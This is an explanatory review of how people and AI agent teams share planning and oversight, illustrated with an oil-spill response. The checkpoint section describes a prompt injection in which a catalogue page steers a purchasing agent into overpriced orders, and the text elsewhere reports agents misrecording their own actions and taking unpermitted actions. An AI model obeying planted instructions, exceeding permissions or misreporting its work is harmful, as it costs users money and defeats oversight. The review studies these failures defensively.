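In the first rule, software applies the edit without a language model. In the second, the planner rewrites the whole plan. In the third, the planner rewrites only S, and the software joins (⊕) the result to the rest of the old plan (P \ S).

| Input | What the officer does | What happens to the graph |
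|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the whole plan | Writes "Keep 500 metres of boom in reserve" | The planner rewrites the plan and may change any of the five subtasks |
| Feedback on a part | Selects "Rank sites" and writes "Give more weight to nesting birds" | The planner rewrites that subtask, which must still take in a slick map and produce a list of sites |
| Single direct edit | Adds "Look up tides" and draws an arrow to "Plan booms" | The graph gains one subtask and one arrow |
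| Compound direct edit | Splits "Plan booms" | "Allocate booms" and "Choose anchor points" replace it, and the outer arrows stay |

The officer can make a compound edit by hand or have the planner draft it. When feedback concerns one part of the plan, the planner receives only that part and the names of the results that pass into or out of it. He et al. withheld the rest because irrelevant detail could lead the planner to break the required format.

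### What people did with these tools

He and colleagues first tested the tools on thirteen volunteers from one industrial research laboratory, all of whom used language models at least daily. Each answered eight questions, four with a basic version of AMBIPOM and four with an advanced one. The basic version offered single edits and feedback on the whole plan. The advanced version added compound edits and feedback on a selected part. Each question came with a draft plan that could contain errors, and the participant had to repair it and get the right answer. One question asked for the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players who had won the same award in different years.

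| Average result | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.712 | 0.635 |
| Essential steps in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Number of editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of direct editing | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The advanced tools made direct editing feel easier but didn't produce better plans. People gave 33 correct answers out of 52 with the advanced tools and 37 out of 52 without them, a difference too small to show that the tools did harm. Within the advanced version, compound edits drafted by the planner were associated with better plans than feedback on a selected part was. To use that feedback well, people had to select the right part as well as describe the change.

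Participants rarely kept to one kind of input. They typically made a broad change with written feedback, fixed the details by hand and ran the plan again. Nobody preferred editing entirely by hand, but people still did it when they knew exactly what they wanted. In the basic version, participants rated how well direct edits matched their intention at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for written feedback, though written feedback took less effort. One participant compared feedback on the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear of wrecking a plan that mostly worked.

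Ten of the thirteen inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and edited it based on what failed. Running early suits subtasks that are easy to repeat, such as the drift forecast. It suits boat orders less well, because the team has already sent the boats by the time it learns that an order was wrong.

Of the 178 written messages, 169 gave instructions, such as telling the planner to split a subtask, and only nine described a fault and asked for a correction. People therefore did most of the diagnosis themselves. This gives them precise control when they are right, but when they are wrong, the planner receives a clear order with no description of the fault to check it against. Participants also checked results less carefully later in the session.

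### Why local repairs can break a plan

The second experiment tested how well the planner, GPT-4o (a 2024 model), carried out feedback. He and colleagues damaged 200 correct plans in known ways to produce 1,150 broken ones and, for each piece of damage, wrote an instruction that would reverse it. The repairs included adding a missing subtask, reassigning a subtask to a different agent, and merging or splitting subtasks.

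The experiment also included a fourth method, in which the planner turned feedback on the whole plan into a sequence of single edits, and software applied them one by one. On the mathematics problems, He and colleagues ran the repaired plans and checked the answers. The table shows the share that were correct:

| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | Selected part rewritten, full plan visible | Sequence of edits |
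|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a subtask | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Change a description | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Change the agent | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Merge consecutive subtasks | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Merge parallel subtasks | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.553 |

These figures exclude repairs that the software could not apply. This matters most for edit sequences, because 53 of the 250 contained an invalid operation. If those count as failures, their average falls from 0.553 to about 0.44.

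Local methods did well when the change was local, such as a new description for one subtask. They did badly when the structure of the plan had to change, because a subtask's correctness also depends on the inputs it gets from neighbouring subtasks and the outputs they need from it. Suppose the officer selects "Rank sites" and asks for one ranking at high tide and another at low tide. The subtask now needs tide times, but no arrow carries them to it, and "Plan booms" still takes a single list. The planner can't change either neighbour, so it has to drop part of the request or force two rankings into one list.

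Missing information explains some of the problem, since letting the planner read the full plan raised the average from 0.545 to 0.657. Letting the planner change the boundary lowered the average to 0.187 without the full plan and 0.506 with it, so the fixed boundary doesn't appear to explain the rest. A planner that is allowed to rename or restructure the results crossing the boundary can easily leave the neighbours with inputs they can't use.

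Edit sequences fail in another way, because each edit depends on the earlier ones leaving the graph in a particular state. If a repair takes five edits, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole sequence has only a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of being right. However, an edit sequence gives the officer a readable list of every change, so a bad change is easier to find than in a rewritten plan, which the officer has to compare with the old one.

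Feedback on a part and edit sequences both left every subtask outside the target unchanged. Rewriting the whole plan left at least 97 per cent of those subtasks unchanged on average for every type of repair. The fear of damaging a good plan therefore looks exaggerated, at least when the feedback is exact. In the benchmark, feedback on the whole plan identified the subtasks by number and described the correct repair, which gave the planner far more information than an officer's comment such as "The tides are wrong" would.

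In a smaller test of naturally occurring faults, He and colleagues collected 51 faulty plans from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had GPT-5.4 play the user. Judging by the accuracy figures, feedback on the whole plan led to correct answers for about 20 of the 51, compared with one for feedback on a selected part. Many of these plans had several connected faults, such as missing arrows and mismatched inputs, so repairing one place was not enough. The simulated user also had to find the faulty part, so some of the failures may come from a bad selection. Such repairs may also be needed less often with newer models, since GPT-5-mini produced only five faulty plans in 200.

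### When the agents have already started

An instruction that arrives during the work has to replace the old plan without discarding what is still useful. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) gives the example of a user who interrupts a coding agent and asks it to keep an existing programming interface and change only the code behind it. Output from the old plan must no longer reach the user, but what the agent learned from reading the code still helps with the new plan. Similarly, if the officer removes the marina from the first day's work, the old marina order must not reach a boat, but the drift forecast remains valid.

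The plan graph helps to separate the two. If the officer corrects the equipment list, "Plan booms" and "Write boat orders" need to run again, but the forecast and the site ranking can stay because they don't depend on the list. Apodex (2026), a developer describing its own agent system, applies this rule through a shared task board that records what each task depends on. When a user sends a message during a run, the lead agent updates the board, invalidates the results that depended on the change, and notifies the working agents. If the message changes the goal itself, the system starts a new task but carries over whatever is still valid. If a dependency is missing from the board, an outdated result can remain in use.

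Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, distinguish requests for a faster answer from updates that change the task. A request such as "I need the plan in five minutes" leaves all the work valid, while an update such as "The harbour is closed" may invalidate half the plan.

Agents often fail to apply a change made partway through a task. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents during 165 tasks on websites. When the interruption added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55 per cent of the tasks, and the weakest completed fewer than a quarter. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. An unsuccessful agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the route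 form, so its answer described the wrong trip. The comparison runs did not include the new requirement, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the task. It also tested only single agents, and a team has more places where an old assumption can remain.

The officer's own instructions can go out of date too. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a language-model supervisor that sends an agent short notes, each of which appears only for the agent's next action. This works for "Check the tide table again", but a ban on dispersant near the shellfish beds must last longer. The officer could give longer-lasting instructions an end date or a condition, as in "Keep the booms at the estuary until the forecast shows the oil moving east".

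Some finished work can't simply be marked as invalid. Miller describes an operator who calls an "Airfield Denial" play for an aircraft already in the air, where the software should treat take-off as complete. That case is easy because the finished work fits the new plan. If the officer bans dispersant after an aircraft has sprayed it, the new plan needs extra work, such as sampling the shellfish beds. Neither plan accounts for a boat halfway to the marina with 800 metres of boom on board, so the planner has to start from the boat's actual position and load, even if the officer can stop it at once.

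Mistakes near the start of a plan do the most damage because every later subtask builds on them. If the officer types 2,000 metres of boom instead of 200, the boom plan and the boat orders can both be useless even if they are prepared exactly as instructed. He et al. recommend that software preview each edit and warn about unconnected subtasks and mismatched inputs. Such checks would catch a missing arrow, and a comparison with the warehouse records would catch the extra zero, but neither would show that the officer had sent the booms to the wrong bay.

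## Hybrid modes and how they compare with the other two

An officer who writes the whole plan can send the booms to the wrong bay, while agents that search for a plan by themselves can perfect one that scores well and still misses the point. Hybrid modes let each side correct the other, at least in principle. There are four common ways to divide the work:

| Form | What people do | What agents do | At the spill |
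|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | Guide the first attempts | Search alone afterwards | The officer corrects the first few boom layouts, then the agents test hundreds more |
| By level | Set the strategy | Choose the tactics | The officer puts the estuary first, and the agents pick boats and anchor points |
| By pooling | Write some of the competing strategies | Write the others | The port's old contingency plan competes with twenty generated ones |
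| By exception | Decide the hard cases | Handle everything else | The agents move boats, and the officer decides about dispersant |

One system can combine several of these. The officer might set priorities in the morning and still get a call about dispersant at night.

### What a hybrid has to beat

A hybrid that outperforms a person working alone may still waste that person's time if the agents would have done better without help. A stricter test is to compare the hybrid with whichever of the two performs better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues made both comparisons in their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations. They tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task than the AI.

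These averages come from experiments published before mid-2023, most of which paired one person with one program that gave advice. Experiments with teams of agents are newer and fewer, and they vary a lot in quality.

### Guidance first, then automatic search

*A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (Daull, Bellot and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways to split one hour between human guidance and automatic search. Its system, CollabToolBuilder, has four agents. A coach decides which tool to build next, a coder writes it as a Python program, a critic accepts it or sends it back, and a "capitalizer" stores the accepted tools in a library. The tools have to turn a title and an abstract into a full survey paper that resembles a real one. Ten young data scientists, only one of them an expert on language models, guided the agents. They could change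 an agent's instructions before it answered, and correct its answer or choose between several candidates afterwards.

| How the hour was split | Average score | Best score | Programs from the automatic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes automatic | 36.8 | 38.8 | 360 |
| 60 minutes of guidance | 33.5 | 34.1 | – |
| 30 of guidance, then 30 automatic | 42.3 | 54.9 | 180 |
| 50 of guidance, then 10 automatic | 46.9 | 59.2 | 60 |

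Both hybrids scored higher than a full hour of either manual or automatic mode, but each result is based on only three runs, and Daull and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. If the reported best score comes from one of those three runs, the other two runs of the 30/30 split averaged 36.0, slightly below the fully automatic average, so one good run would account for that split's whole lead. The 50/10 split's lead depends less on its best run, since its other two runs would average 40.8. Chance differences of a few points also seem likely, because the best half-hour automatic run scored 39.6, more than the best full-hour one.

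The results may also contain a copying mistake. The fully automatic hour has a similarity of 0.412 for the document's plan and 0.368 for its content, and the fully guided hour has the same two numbers swapped.

The score measures how closely the generated document resembles the original. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar the lists are. It does this for parts such as the plan and the content, and adds measures of length and coverage. The part of the score for references was not ready at the time of the experiment. A high score therefore shows that a document covers similar material to the original at a similar length. It can't show that the claims are true or that the cited papers support them, and a survey that was better organised than the original would lose points for it.

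The explanation for the result is more persuasive than the numbers. Participants knew things the agents could discover only by trial and error, or not at all, such as which code libraries were available, which databases they could use and where the passwords were. After one participant supplied such missing details, the coder produced valid requests on its next attempt. Participants also turned vague goals into exact specifications and caught programs with misleading output that the critic had accepted because they ran. They spent 80 per cent of their time on the coder's work and 15 per cent on the coach's.

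An hour of guidance with no automatic search may have come last because the participants had little time left to use what they had taught the agents. They also got tired, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It also doesn't show how people would do in manual mode, because the agents wrote the programs even in the fully guided hour.

Daull and colleagues also used the system in a contest on marine pollution. It built tools for weather updates and forecasting where pollutants would drift. The first versions failed because access codes and web addresses were missing. Experts found the later versions useful, but there was no comparison with another method.

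The drawback of guidance at the start is that early mistakes spread. Daull and colleagues saw wrong feedback compound through later rounds and concluded that the system needs a way to delete it from memory. If the officer tells the agents that a channel is six metres deep when it is two, the agents could spend the night refining layouts for boats that will run aground.

### People set the strategy, agents choose the tactics

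Dividing the work by level suits decisions that are made at different frequencies. The officer can reconsider the priorities twice a day, while the boats may need new positions every few minutes. The plays from the previous section work this way.

*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version called HMS-HI, for a simulated chemical spill in a city. Three experts work with five agents. The incident commander makes the final strategic decisions, while the agents merge sensor data, predict how the chemical will spread, plan routes, criticise plans and report to the experts. Everyone works from one shared record of the situation.

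A program suggests who should do each task. It lists how much of each skill the task requires (R) and how much of each skill a person or agent has (C), then calculates the match:

Match = (C · R) / (|C| × |R|)

The program looks for the assignments that give the highest total match without overloading anyone, and the experts can overrule it. The formula is flawed because it compares only the proportions of the skills. If a task requires 0.8 of chemistry and 0.6 of logistics, an expert with exactly those skills gets a perfect match of 1, but so does a beginner with 0.08 and 0.06.

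Melih and colleagues compared four arrangements, with 20 simulated hours for each:

| Arrangement | Casualties | Minutes to contain a spill | Resources wrongly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts alone | 185.4 | 55.2 | 8.1% |
| Five agents alone | 240.1 | 24.1 | 42.5% |
| Agents write a plan, the commander accepts or rejects it | 112.9 | 41.8 | 19.3% |
| Experts and agents share the work | 31.5 | 29.5 | 5.2% |

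The last row shows a combination far ahead of both people and agents alone, which would be a striking exception to the meta-analysis, but it isn't clear that the experts were real people. Melih and colleagues write that they recruited six participants, but they give no details of recruitment, consent or ethical review, and one figure is still labelled a "placeholder". Three of the four arrangements needed a team of experts, so each of the six people would have spent about 30 hours in the simulator, not counting further tests with parts of the system switched off. That is possible, but they would have known the scenario very well by the end. Until someone repeats the experiment with documented participants, these figures shouldn't count as evidence that the design works.

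Even with real participants, the comparison would not isolate the effect of sharing the work, because three experts contribute in the last arrangement while only the commander reviews the plan in the one above it.

The account of how accept-or-reject failed is still useful as a warning. In one run, an unexpected explosion happened 28 minutes in. The agents spent four minutes writing a new 25-step plan, and the commander, who had not followed their work, rejected it. The response then stalled for eight minutes. An officer who can only accept or reject a plan has to either approve it with a known fault or delay all of it, and can't tell the agents what the fault is.

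Dividing the work by level also leaves nobody to correct a bad strategy, since the agents only work out how to carry it out. One remedy is for agents to advise on the strategy while the person still decides. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) tested this in December 2024 on 976 managers recruited online. Each manager wrote a strategy for a profitable technology company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, then revised it alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with a small team of agents called Aristotle.

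The team also ran on GPT-4o, so any difference between the two came from how the agents were organised. An orchestrator passed each request to either a "brainstormer", which proposed strategies as causal theories about why the company would succeed, or a "coach", which explained and gave guidance. The full version of Aristotle has ten agents, but the experiment used these three. Two experts rated every strategy without knowing how the manager had produced it.

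| Change compared with managers who revised alone | GPT-4o chat | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated by experts from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 (no clear effect) |
| Chance of success, rated by experts | +6.2 points | −0.9 points (no clear effect) |
| Chance of success, estimated by the manager | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 | +0.23 |

The ordinary chat window, though simpler, improved managers' strategies on average. The team of agents did not, but it made managers more optimistic about their strategies. This is worrying for oversight, because a person who has become more confident in a plan has less reason to look for its faults.

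The results varied with experience. Among the 184 participants with at least ten years in management, the team of agents raised expert-rated quality by 0.42 points, while the chat window had no clear effect. Camuffo and colleagues describe this as improvement without inflated confidence, although the group's confidence also rose by 0.39 points. Better strategies justify at least some of that rise. Among the 113 with doctorates, the team of agents raised participants' own estimates of success by 8.4 points with no clear gain in quality. These groups are small, and with so many outcomes and subgroups, a few such differences could arise by chance.

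The experiment deliberately put Aristotle at a disadvantage by using a simple problem and a cut-down system, so a fuller version might still help. The managers also used the AI very little. The 603 whose messages Camuffo and colleagues analysed sent about two each. The experiment had no group of strategies written by GPT-4o alone, so it can't show whether the managers added anything.

### Human-written and generated strategies in one pool

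With a pool, nobody has to know in advance whether people or agents write better strategies, because a test or a vote decides. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied pools of agents that answer difficult questions. The strategies are ways of working, such as reasoning without tools or searching the web before writing any code. People designed the first fifteen agents, all of which ran on the same model. In each round, every agent sees all the answers from the previous round and answers again. When the model judges that the agents agree enough, a majority vote decides the final answer.

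Chen and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to design 25 new agents and kept the 15 that did best on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from many subjects. They sampled 25,000 groups of 15 from the combined pool of 30 agents and picked the three best groups, which each contained between seven and ten of the human-designed agents.

| Model and test | Human-designed agents | Mixed group |
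|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 32.3% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 198 science questions | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60 competition maths problems | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 198 science questions | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60 competition maths problems | 83.3% | 86.7% |

The mixed group never did worse, but most of the gains were tiny. With the stronger model, the average over the three tests rose by 0.2 points, and the gain on the science questions was less than half a question. With the weaker model, the average rose by 2.2 points, and the group got about five more science questions and two more maths problems right.

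Even these gains come partly from how the agents were selected. Chen and colleagues chose the generated agents by their results on Humanity's Last Exam, so it was no longer a fair test of them. The best few of 25,000 groups will also look good partly by luck. When the system drew its agents at random in each round from the three best groups, the stronger model's average fell to 71.9 per cent, compared with 72.3 for the human-designed agents alone.

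Chen and colleagues also don't report results for a group made up entirely of generated agents, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The small gain could come from mixing two sources of ideas or from replacing weak human designs with better generated ones. In the second case, people would contribute nothing once the generated agents were ready.

The experiment shows more clearly how a pool of agents can lose a correct answer. After the first round, at least one of the fifteen human-designed agents had the right answer to 52 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, although the average agent was right on only 21 per cent. By the sixth round the agents had converged and the average had risen to 32 per cent, but on many questions they had abandoned the correct answer, and the share with at least one right answer had fallen to 34 per cent.

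The same could happen at the spill. Suppose whoever wrote the port's contingency plan knew about a sandbar that isn't on the chart. The plan would lose a vote against twenty agents that all use the chart, and it would win in a simulator only if the simulator included the sandbar.

### Agents act, people take the hard cases

A division by exception saves the most human time, but it works only if the hard cases reach a person. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 397 tasks for testing how results change as people take a larger part. The tasks include changing airline bookings, fixing telephone faults, coding, planning research and bargaining. The experiments compare three levels of the Human Agency Scale: full automation, equal partnership and human-led work. They omit H2, the level closest to a division by exception, in which the agent asks for human input only at key points.

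GPT-4.1 simulated the people in these experiments, playing a customer or colleague with information that the agents did not have. Wu and colleagues tested five models as agents. Moving from full automation to equal partnership raised the share of completed tasks by 8.4 points on average, but the effect varied widely. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the completion rate rose from 13.3 to 66.7 per cent on research tasks but fell from 16.1 to 9.7 per cent on airline bookings, a loss of two tasks out of 31. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, gained nothing on average because it couldn't use what the simulated person told it.

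The amount of human input didn't predict the gain. GPT-4.1 improved sharply on research tasks with the simulated person taking about 20 per cent of the steps. When Claude Sonnet 4 bargained, the person took 94 per cent of the steps and the success rate stayed at zero.

Wu and colleagues then raised participation further, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Share of tasks completed | Full automation | Equal partnership | Person leads |
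|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The last column's label, "Person leads", overstates the role of the simulated person, who only volunteered a prepared piece of information at a fixed point, without waiting for a question. With this change, 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded failed. In research, eight tasks went from failure to success and seven went the other way. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures they examined to information that arrived too early, repeated what the agent already knew or distracted it.

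They also tested which kind of input solves which problem. A person could clarify the task, give feedback on a draft, control an action by approving or stopping it, or do all three. The first five rows below show the share of previously failed tasks that the agent then completed. The last row shows the share of tasks in which the agent took no protected action without permission.

| Problem | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
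|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks information | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| A requirement is hidden | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people want different things | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| The work needs repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changes partway | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| An action needs permission | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

An agent that lacks a fact does best when it can ask before committing to a plan, and a draft that has to satisfy several people improves most through feedback. For actions that need permission, only the power to approve or refuse is reliable. Offering all three kinds of input beat the best single kind only when the goal changed partway, and only 18 tasks were built around that problem. Some of the other differences amount to one or two tasks, so the table is stronger evidence for matching the input to the problem than for limiting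 people to one kind.

Wu and colleagues also gave the simulated person different personalities while keeping the task, information and permissions the same. The success rate varied by 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, although the share of steps the person took hardly changed.

The benchmark favors human participation because its designers gave the simulated person facts that the agents needed and couldn't find. It measures how much such facts help when a person has them, but not how often real people have them. Unlike a real officer, a simulated one also never gets bored, misses a message or falls asleep.

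### When a combination can win

Some simple arithmetic connects these results. Suppose the agents choose the right bay in 80 per cent of cases and the officer chooses it in 70 per cent. Their successes could overlap like this:

| Share of cases | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents right | 60% | 20% |
| Agents wrong | 10% | 10% |

A perfect rule for combining the officer and the agents would be right in 90 per cent of cases, since at least one of them is right that often. If they settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, they would be right in 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 per cent of cases, which is better than the officer alone but worse than the agents alone, as in the average result of the meta-analysis.

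The general formula is:

Gain over the agents alone = h × (share that only the officer gets right) − m × (share that only the agents get right)

Here h is the chance that the rule takes the officer's answer when only the officer is right, and m is the chance that it does so when only the agents are right. With the numbers above, 0.10h has to exceed 0.20m, so the rule must be more than twice as likely to follow the officer when only the officer is right as when only the agents are. If h is 0.8 and m is 0.1, the combination is right in 86 per cent of cases, more often than either the officer or the agents alone.

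The person must therefore know something the agents don't. Otherwise, the person is never the only one who is right, and no rule can produce a gain. Participants who knew where the passwords were had this kind of knowledge. The rule must also use the knowledge without letting in too many of the person's mistakes. TUMIX's repeated rounds lost right answers already in the pool, and unrequested advice in the HAS-Bench research tasks did almost as much harm as good.

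The formula works the same way if the officer is stronger, so it doesn't explain why combinations in the meta-analysis gained when the person was better. They probably gained because the person usually made the final choice in those experiments, and someone who is good at a task can more easily tell when the advice is wrong.

None of the five newer experiments cleanly replicates the meta-analysis, which would require results for people alone, agents alone and the two together. Only HMS-HI reports all three, and its participants may not have existed. The other four suggest that the meta-analysis's average obscures large differences between tasks, and that people and agents together can do well when a person supplies missing facts early.

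All five used models from 2025 or earlier. Better models should reduce the share of cases in which the person outperforms them through skill. But they will still lack information that no one has given them, such as the location of an uncharted sandbar or a promise the officer made to the fishing cooperative by telephone.

### The modes side by side

Few of these experiments were designed to measure precision, flexibility or oversight, so some cells in the table below use a related measure, such as similarity to a target document.

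| Mode | Precision | Flexibility | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Low if the goal leaves things out: GPT-4.1 alone completed 13% of the research tasks that Wu and colleagues set, against 67% with a simulated partner | High: the agents that Daull and colleagues tested wrote 360 programs in an hour | Low: agents avoided unauthorised actions in 27 points fewer tasks than with a partner, on average over the five models of Wu and colleagues |
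| Manual | High: participants rated direct edits 6.4 out of 7 for matching their intention, as He and colleagues found | Low: repairing a small plan took the same participants about 8 minutes, even with a planner's help | High at first: He and colleagues' participants checked results less carefully later in the session |
| Hybrid, in sequence | Probably higher: 50 minutes of guidance and 10 of search scored 46.9, against 36.8 for search alone, in the trial by Daull and colleagues | Good: the ten automatic minutes still produced 60 programs | Weak after the handover: early human mistakes spread into later work |
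| Hybrid, by level | Unproven: Melih and colleagues report 5% of resources wrongly assigned, against 8% for experts alone, but the experts may not be real | Good for small teams: flexible interfaces helped people with four robots but not with eight, as Parasuraman and colleagues found | At risk: a team of agents raised managers' confidence but not average quality, as Camuffo and colleagues found |
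| Hybrid, by pooling | Almost unchanged: mixing added 0.2 points with the stronger model that Chen and colleagues used, and 2.2 with the weaker | Shrinks with each round: questions with at least one right answer fell from 52% to 34% | None during the run: a vote between agents makes the final choice |
| Hybrid, by exception | Higher if the agents ask: clarification rescued 48% of failures from missing information, in the tests by Wu and colleagues | Good: all three kinds of input together rescued 44% of failures when the goal changed | High for listed actions: with an approval step alone, agents took no protected action without permission |

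## Where to place human checkpoints

When agents handle routine work and people handle the exceptions, someone has to decide where to place checkpoints and what triggers them. An officer responding to an oil spill, for example, could spend the night approving fuel orders if there are too many checkpoints, or learn of a mistake only after it has damaged the beach if there are too few.

### Four places for a review

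| Position | What the officer looks at | What a catch saves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plan | The draft, before any boat moves | All the work that would follow from a wrong goal | Mistakes in carrying the plan out |
| During the work | A result partway, such as the ranking of sites | The steps that would build on it | Mistakes in later steps |
| Before release | The finished boat orders, which the software holds back | The harm, but not the wasted work | Details, if there is too much to read at once |
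| On a sample afterwards | One booking in ten, say | Repeats of the same mistake | Any single mistake outside the sample |

Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions doesn't hold up any work, so it isn't strictly a checkpoint. It suits errors that recur and can still be corrected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order without asking. One supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. If a buyer had checked a random tenth of the orders each day, there would have been a 98.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of seeing at least one of the forty, and the first would have turned up after about ten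 orders on average. The same sample has only a 10 per cent chance of including a one-off mistake, and the check comes after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action can't be undone, as with spraying from an aircraft.

Designers can specify checkpoints in a file that the agents can't change. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which this file marks human review as mandatory, available when an agent requests it, or unnecessary. Software between the agents and their tools intercepts each action, then allows it, blocks it, changes the offending part (by deleting a customer's name, for instance) or holds it for a person to review. In the paper's example, every attempt to write a note waits for approval, and any agent can request a review at other times. Luo and Leon-Garcia tested a prototype on three applications, with 50 runs each, but a script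 approved every request. The runs therefore show that the software can stop at the specified points, but they didn't test how well a person would review the actions.

### What sets off a checkpoint

| Trigger | How software can detect it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | A list of commands that nobody can undo | One command may delete a spare copy or the only copy |
| Cost above a limit | A price check on each action, plus a running total | Small orders slip through if there is no total |
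| Action outside the granted scope | A comparison with the agent's permissions | A foolish action can be within scope |
| Low confidence | The agent's own estimate, or its record on similar steps | The agent may be sure and wrong |
| Disagreement among agents | A comparison of answers that they reached separately | Agents with the same blind spot agree |
| Unclear instruction | A plan for each plausible reading, then a comparison of the plans | The agents may all miss the intended reading |

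Irreversibility, cost and scope describe an action's impact. Ordinary software can check them without a language model, so an agent can't get past the checks with a persuasive argument. The forty overpriced orders show why the total needs a limit as well as each action. Luo and Leon-Garcia's example file caps a whole run at one dollar, three minutes and forty language-model calls.

Some high-impact decisions cost nothing and break no rule. The drift agent might discard the readings from a buoy whose clock is wrong. The forecast then shifts by five kilometres, and no command on any list has run. Finding such a decision requires something that reads the agents' work and judges which choices matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can do this for software projects. They used three kinds of case:

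- They deleted requirements from a task document and had the models look for behaviour in the program that the document no longer settled.
- They replaced five behaviours in a program with different ones that still passed all the existing tests.
- They took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided.

Eight models were tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. On the deleted requirements, their F1 scores (which penalise both missed and false findings, with 1 being perfect) ranged from 0.12 to 0.49 when they read the material directly. Sorting the evidence into a graph of what the program did raised the range to 0.22 to 0.56. On the real sessions, no model scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures, with or without the graph. Those sessions also include only decisions that a user noticed and disliked, so they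 don't measure how well a model would find the ones that everybody missed. A monitor like this can usefully supplement a fixed list of triggers, but it is far too unreliable to replace one.

### Approval for impact, a question for ambiguity

An officer who tells the agents to "keep the channel clear" may mean clear of oil, which calls for a boom across it, or clear for ships, which a boom would block. Suppose the agents choose the boom and ask, "Place 300 metres of boom across the channel. Approve?" A tired officer may well approve, because the request looks like a competent answer to the order. Asking "Clear of oil, or clear for ships?" takes no longer to answer and tells the agents which meaning the officer intended.

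High impact and ambiguity therefore need different checkpoints. Spraying dispersant is a high-impact decision even when the instruction is perfectly clear, and it calls for approval from someone with the authority to give it. An unclear instruction calls for a question to whoever gave it, ideally before the agents plan anything. The tests by Wu and colleagues pointed the same way, since approval reliably prevented unauthorised actions while clarification did more for agents that lacked a fact. An action can also need both:

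| | Clear instruction | Unclear instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Go ahead | Take the likeliest reading and record it |
| High impact | Ask for approval | Ask the question, then ask for approval of the result |

Approval works badly on ambiguous tasks because the reviewer has no standard to judge by. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. In two of the hotel bookings, the participant missed an error that the researchers had recorded. In one of these, the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and the participant couldn't say whether that was wrong.

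Software can detect an ambiguity by drafting a plan for each reading of the instruction and comparing the drafts. It should ask the officer which reading is correct only when the plans differ in something that matters. If both readings of "clear" led to the same boats and booms, the question would waste the officer's time. Even when the plans differ, asking can't help if the true meaning is not among the readings.

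### Why stated confidence is a weak signal

A checkpoint that sends a person only the answers in which an agent reports less than, say, 80 per cent confidence can miss serious misunderstandings. The same model generates both the answer and the confidence figure, so a misunderstanding that makes the answer wrong usually affects the figure too. For example, an agent that took "clear" to mean "clear of oil" can be 99 per cent sure about the boom, because the boom is right on that reading.

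Agents can also wrongly describe what they have just done, which was the most frequent error that Zhou and colleagues saw. In one travel booking, the activity list recorded a click on 4 July while the screen showed 9 July. An agent with a false record of its own action has no reason to report doubt.

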